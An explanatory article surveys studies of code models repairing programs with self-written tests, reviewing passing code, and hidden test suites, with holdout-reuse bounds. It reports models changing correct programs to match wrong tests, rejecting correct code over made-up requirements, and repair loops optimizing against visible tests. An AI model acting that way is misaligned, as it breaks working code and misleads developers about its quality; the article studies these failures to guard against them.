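Most programming tasks have no old version of the program to supply the expected outputs, so a model that writes its own tests has to predict them. *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of wrong predictions. Four models from 2024 each wrote a program and ten tests per problem. Each model then had up to two rounds to repair its program, using the expected and actual outputs for each failed test. The scores below are from HumanEval+.

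| Model | First draft | Repaired with the benchmark's tests | Repaired with its own tests | Own suites with every answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.0% | 94.5% | 79.3% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 92.1% | 85.4% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 81.7% | 84.1% | 75.6% | 45% |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.8% | 81.7% | 67.1% | 49% |

Repair with the benchmark's tests has an advantage because some of those tests also count towards the score. But when models used their own tests for repair, every model scored lower than it had with its first draft.

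The models predicted 85% to 90% of individual answers correctly, but each problem had ten tests, and one wrong answer in any of them is enough to make a correct program fail.

Wrong answers in self-written tests do the most harm when the first drafts are good. About 88% of GPT-4o's drafts were correct, and 41% of the test suites contained a wrong answer. If those suites were spread evenly across the problems, about 36 correct programs out of every 100 drafts would go to repair, along with at most 12 wrong ones. Chen, Tao and colleagues found that most programs that failed the self-written tests on HumanEval and MBPP were correct.

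In one example, GPT-4o had to find the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it. Its program was right, but its test expected the answer 1 where the correct answer was 4. GPT-4o changed the program to match the test.

Telling the model less about its failures reduced the damage. After two rounds of repair, Claude scored 86.6% when it learned only that its program had failed, compared with 79.3% when it also saw the supposed right answer. Writing more tests didn't help. When GPT-4o wrote 20 tests per problem instead of 10, the share of test suites with no mistakes fell from 59% to 48%, and its score after one round of repair was slightly lower.

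On harder problems, a failed test is more likely to mean that the program is wrong. GPT-4o's score on 450 LiveCodeBench problems rose from 46.0% to 48.0% with full feedback, and to 49.1% when the feedback showed only that the program had failed. The other three models' scores still fell with full feedback.

The researchers also tried leaving out the expected answers. They showed the model how the program's variables changed as it ran on the model's own test inputs, and the model had to judge from this whether anything was wrong. After two rounds, all four models improved on LiveCodeBench, but only by 0.5 to 1.6 points. Results on the easier problems were mixed.

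Newer models still make these mistakes. When Chen, Zhu and colleagues had models write whole programs and state expected answers, 65% of gpt-oss-20b's correct programs failed the model's own tests, as did 49% of qwen3.6's and 13% of GPT-5.6-luna's. Some wrong programs also passed both the typical input and the model's own tests. Of these, the edge input caught 8 of 9 from gpt-oss-20b, 5 of 10 from qwen3.6 and 4 of 15 from GPT-5.6-luna.

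There is only weak evidence that another model's tests catch more wrong repairs than a model's own tests, even though a model's own tests might share its misunderstanding of the task. On 21 tasks where every model had written usable inputs, a model's own inputs accepted an average of 16% of its wrong repairs, and other models' inputs accepted 19%. The strongest writer's inputs generally worked best, whichever model had done the repair. This suggests choosing the most capable test writer available rather than just a different one, but the researchers ran the comparison after seeing their main results and treat it only as a hypothesis.

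### More review after the tests pass

Another option is to have a model look for remaining bugs once the visible tests pass. In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) measured the effect of such review without test feedback. They repeatedly asked a model to fix any bugs in 800 C++ programs that people had submitted to programming contests, some correct and some not. The model saw only the current program, with no test results or record of earlier rounds. They scored each version with hidden tests.

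Their repair rate is the chance that a wrong program becomes correct after the next round, and their damage rate is the chance that a correct one becomes wrong. The table gives both rates for runs in which the model always produced its most likely output.

| Model and type of edit | Started correct: repair | Started correct: damage | Started wrong: repair | Started wrong: damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
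| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one bug at a time | 6.2% | 29.3% | 2.3% | 26.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whole program | 4.0% | 16.5% | 10.1% | 7.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, one bug at a time | 4.1% | 42.4% | 0.4% | 44.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, whole program | 1.6% | 9.9% | 1.9% | 6.3% |

Each rate covers every round of a run, so a program that started correct could break and later recover. The damage rate was higher in seven of these eight pairs. It was also higher in all eight pairs from runs with more random output, although some of those differences were tiny. Gemini did better at repair only when it rewrote whole programs that started out wrong.

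Even those rates would be too poor for reviewing code that has passed its tests, because most such code is already correct. Suppose 100 programs pass the visible tests and 25 of them are wrong. With a repair rate of 10.1% and a damage rate of 7.3%, one round of review would fix about 2.5 programs and break about 5.5. With three correct programs for every wrong one, review fixes more programs than it breaks only if the repair rate is more than three times the damage rate.

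More rounds of repair don't necessarily lead to a final program. One program calculated the length of a piece of text as `l - k + 1`. Gemini flagged this as a bug and removed the `+ 1`, although its own explanation gave `l - k + 1` as the right length. In the next round it flagged the new version as a bug and put the `+ 1` back. Because it had no record of its earlier edit, it would have repeated this cycle forever. Some cycles of this kind alternated between a correct program and a wrong one.

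A developer could rerun the visible tests after each review and discard any edit that failed them. This would catch some of the damage, but Wang-Lin and colleagues did not try it. They also tested only two small models on single-file programs.

Larger models show the same tendency to find faults that aren't there, at least when they only give a verdict. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models both correct and faulty solutions to short programming tasks and asked whether each solution met the task description. Claude 4.5 Sonnet rejected 26% to 62% of the correct solutions, depending on the benchmark and the prompt, and accepted no more than 7% of the faulty ones. GPT-4o rejected 26% of correct HumanEval solutions when it answered only yes or no, but 73% when it also had to explain its objection and supply a fix.

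Some of those rejections may have been fair. Liu and colleagues found faults in 11% of HumanEval's reference solutions, and MBPP's descriptions are vague. But nearly half of the explanations for rejecting correct code were claims of a logical error, often without an example to demonstrate it. Another 14% were based on a requirement that was not in the task.

Jin and Chen counted the models' verdicts, not the effects of applying the fixes. A needless rewrite can still be correct, so their results show that larger models also raise false alarms, but not that they have damage rates like those above. Jin and Chen propose running both the original program and the suggested fix on tests before accepting the change. That would make review safer, but it depends on having good tests.

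### Holding tests back

Developers can use hidden tests to judge how far to trust a pass on the visible tests, as long as the repair loop can't optimize against the hidden ones. Hidden tests don't improve the code by themselves.

*Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (Rehan, 2026) describes a repair loop that revises the written instructions for an AI agent, such as a customer service assistant, rather than ordinary code. One model turns a specification into visible and hidden tests, and another revises the instructions until the visible tests pass. The hidden tests are stored separately, where the second model can't access them. They include rewordings of the visible cases and values right at a limit, such as an order that exactly meets the threshold for a refund.

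Rehan ran four kinds of agent three times each, all using Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the first version of the specifications, 11 of 12 runs passed every visible test, and the finished instructions passed an average of 97.3% of the hidden tests. Rehan then changed the requirements and had the loop adapt the existing instructions. Only 7 of 12 runs then passed every visible test, and they passed an average of 77.7% of the hidden tests. The gap between visible and hidden pass rates grew from about 3 points to 22.

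Each version typically cost $2 to $3 and took 30 to 60 minutes. Hiding tests also has a drawback, because the loop can't use them to find mistakes. The customer service assistant had about 47 visible tests and 45 hidden ones, so nearly half of the tests weren't used in the revisions. Rehan didn't compare this with making all the tests visible, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the split led to better instructions. And since one model wrote both suites from the same specification, the same misinterpretation of a requirement could appear in both.

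For real use, Rehan recommends making any failed hidden tests visible and running the loop again. This makes good use of the tests, but it also makes the next measurement of the gap unreliable. Suppose 5 of 45 hidden tests fail and become visible. The old instructions passed the other 40, so the new instructions will probably do well on those too, even if they have many other faults. Measuring the gap again requires new hidden tests.

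### How feedback uses up a hidden suite

A hidden test suite loses some of its independence even if the model learns only whether the tests passed. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues studied this problem in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) for statistics and machine learning, where analysts often check one model after another on the same held-back data. Their paper followed the same group's *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014).

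Their argument carries over to code if the tests are a random sample from a large pool. Call the share of the whole pool that a program fails its true failure rate, and the share of the n sampled tests that it fails its observed failure rate. The reasoning has three steps:

1. Take a program chosen without any knowledge of the sampled tests. By a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that its true failure rate exceeds the observed one by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²).
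2. Now let the loop receive k pass/fail answers before it settles on a program. The answers can form at most 2^k different sequences. If we hold the model's random choices fixed, each sequence leads to one final program, so the loop is choosing from at most 2^k programs.
3. The chance that at least one of those programs looks better than it is by t or more is at most 2^k × e^(−2nt²).

Setting this last chance equal to d and solving for t gives the bound. With probability at least 1 − d, the true failure rate exceeds the observed one by no more than:

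t = √((k ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / (2n))

A tighter limit applies if the final program passes every test. A program with true failure rate p passes n random tests with probability (1 − p)^n, which is at most e^(−np). The same three steps then show that the true failure rate is at most (k ln 2 + ln(1/d))/n. The table gives both limits for 200 tests and 95% confidence.

| Answers fed back | Most by which true failure can exceed observed failure | Highest true failure rate if all 200 tests pass |
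|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 points | 1.5% |
| 10 | 16 points | 5% |
| 50 | 31 points | 19% |

These are worst-case guarantees, not forecasts, and the real loss of independence will usually be smaller.

The amount of information the loop receives matters more than the number of answers. Suppose it receives one verdict on the whole suite each round and stops at the first pass. Over 50 rounds, it can accept one of only 50 programs, rather than one of 2^50, and the highest true failure rate falls from 19% to about 3.5%. Dwork and colleagues use the same idea in SparseValidate, which relies on most answers being the same so that the full record of answers stays short.

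Detailed feedback makes the suite an unreliable measure much sooner. With 200 tests, the general bound on the gap reaches 100 points after about 573 bits of feedback, or roughly 70 characters of plain text. Returning a single failed test, with its input and expected answer, could easily exceed that.

A second method, Thresholdout, limits what each answer reveals. In a repair loop, it would compare the visible and hidden failure rates. If they were close, it would confirm only that. Otherwise, it would return a figure with random noise added. The number of checks a suite can support then grows exponentially with its size, provided that the number of times the check detects overfitting grows no faster than the square of the suite's size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) calls that condition a limitation and offers an alternative for confirming finished hypotheses.

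None of these percentages applies directly to real test suites, which aren't random samples. Developers choose tests deliberately, often several for the same feature, and 200 related tests may reveal no more than a few independent ones. The pool may also differ from the inputs users send. Even a true failure rate of 1% could be serious if that 1% includes a security hole. The bound is more useful as a reason to give the loop as little information from the hidden suite as possible, and to write fresh tests for the final check if earlier results have already guided repairs.
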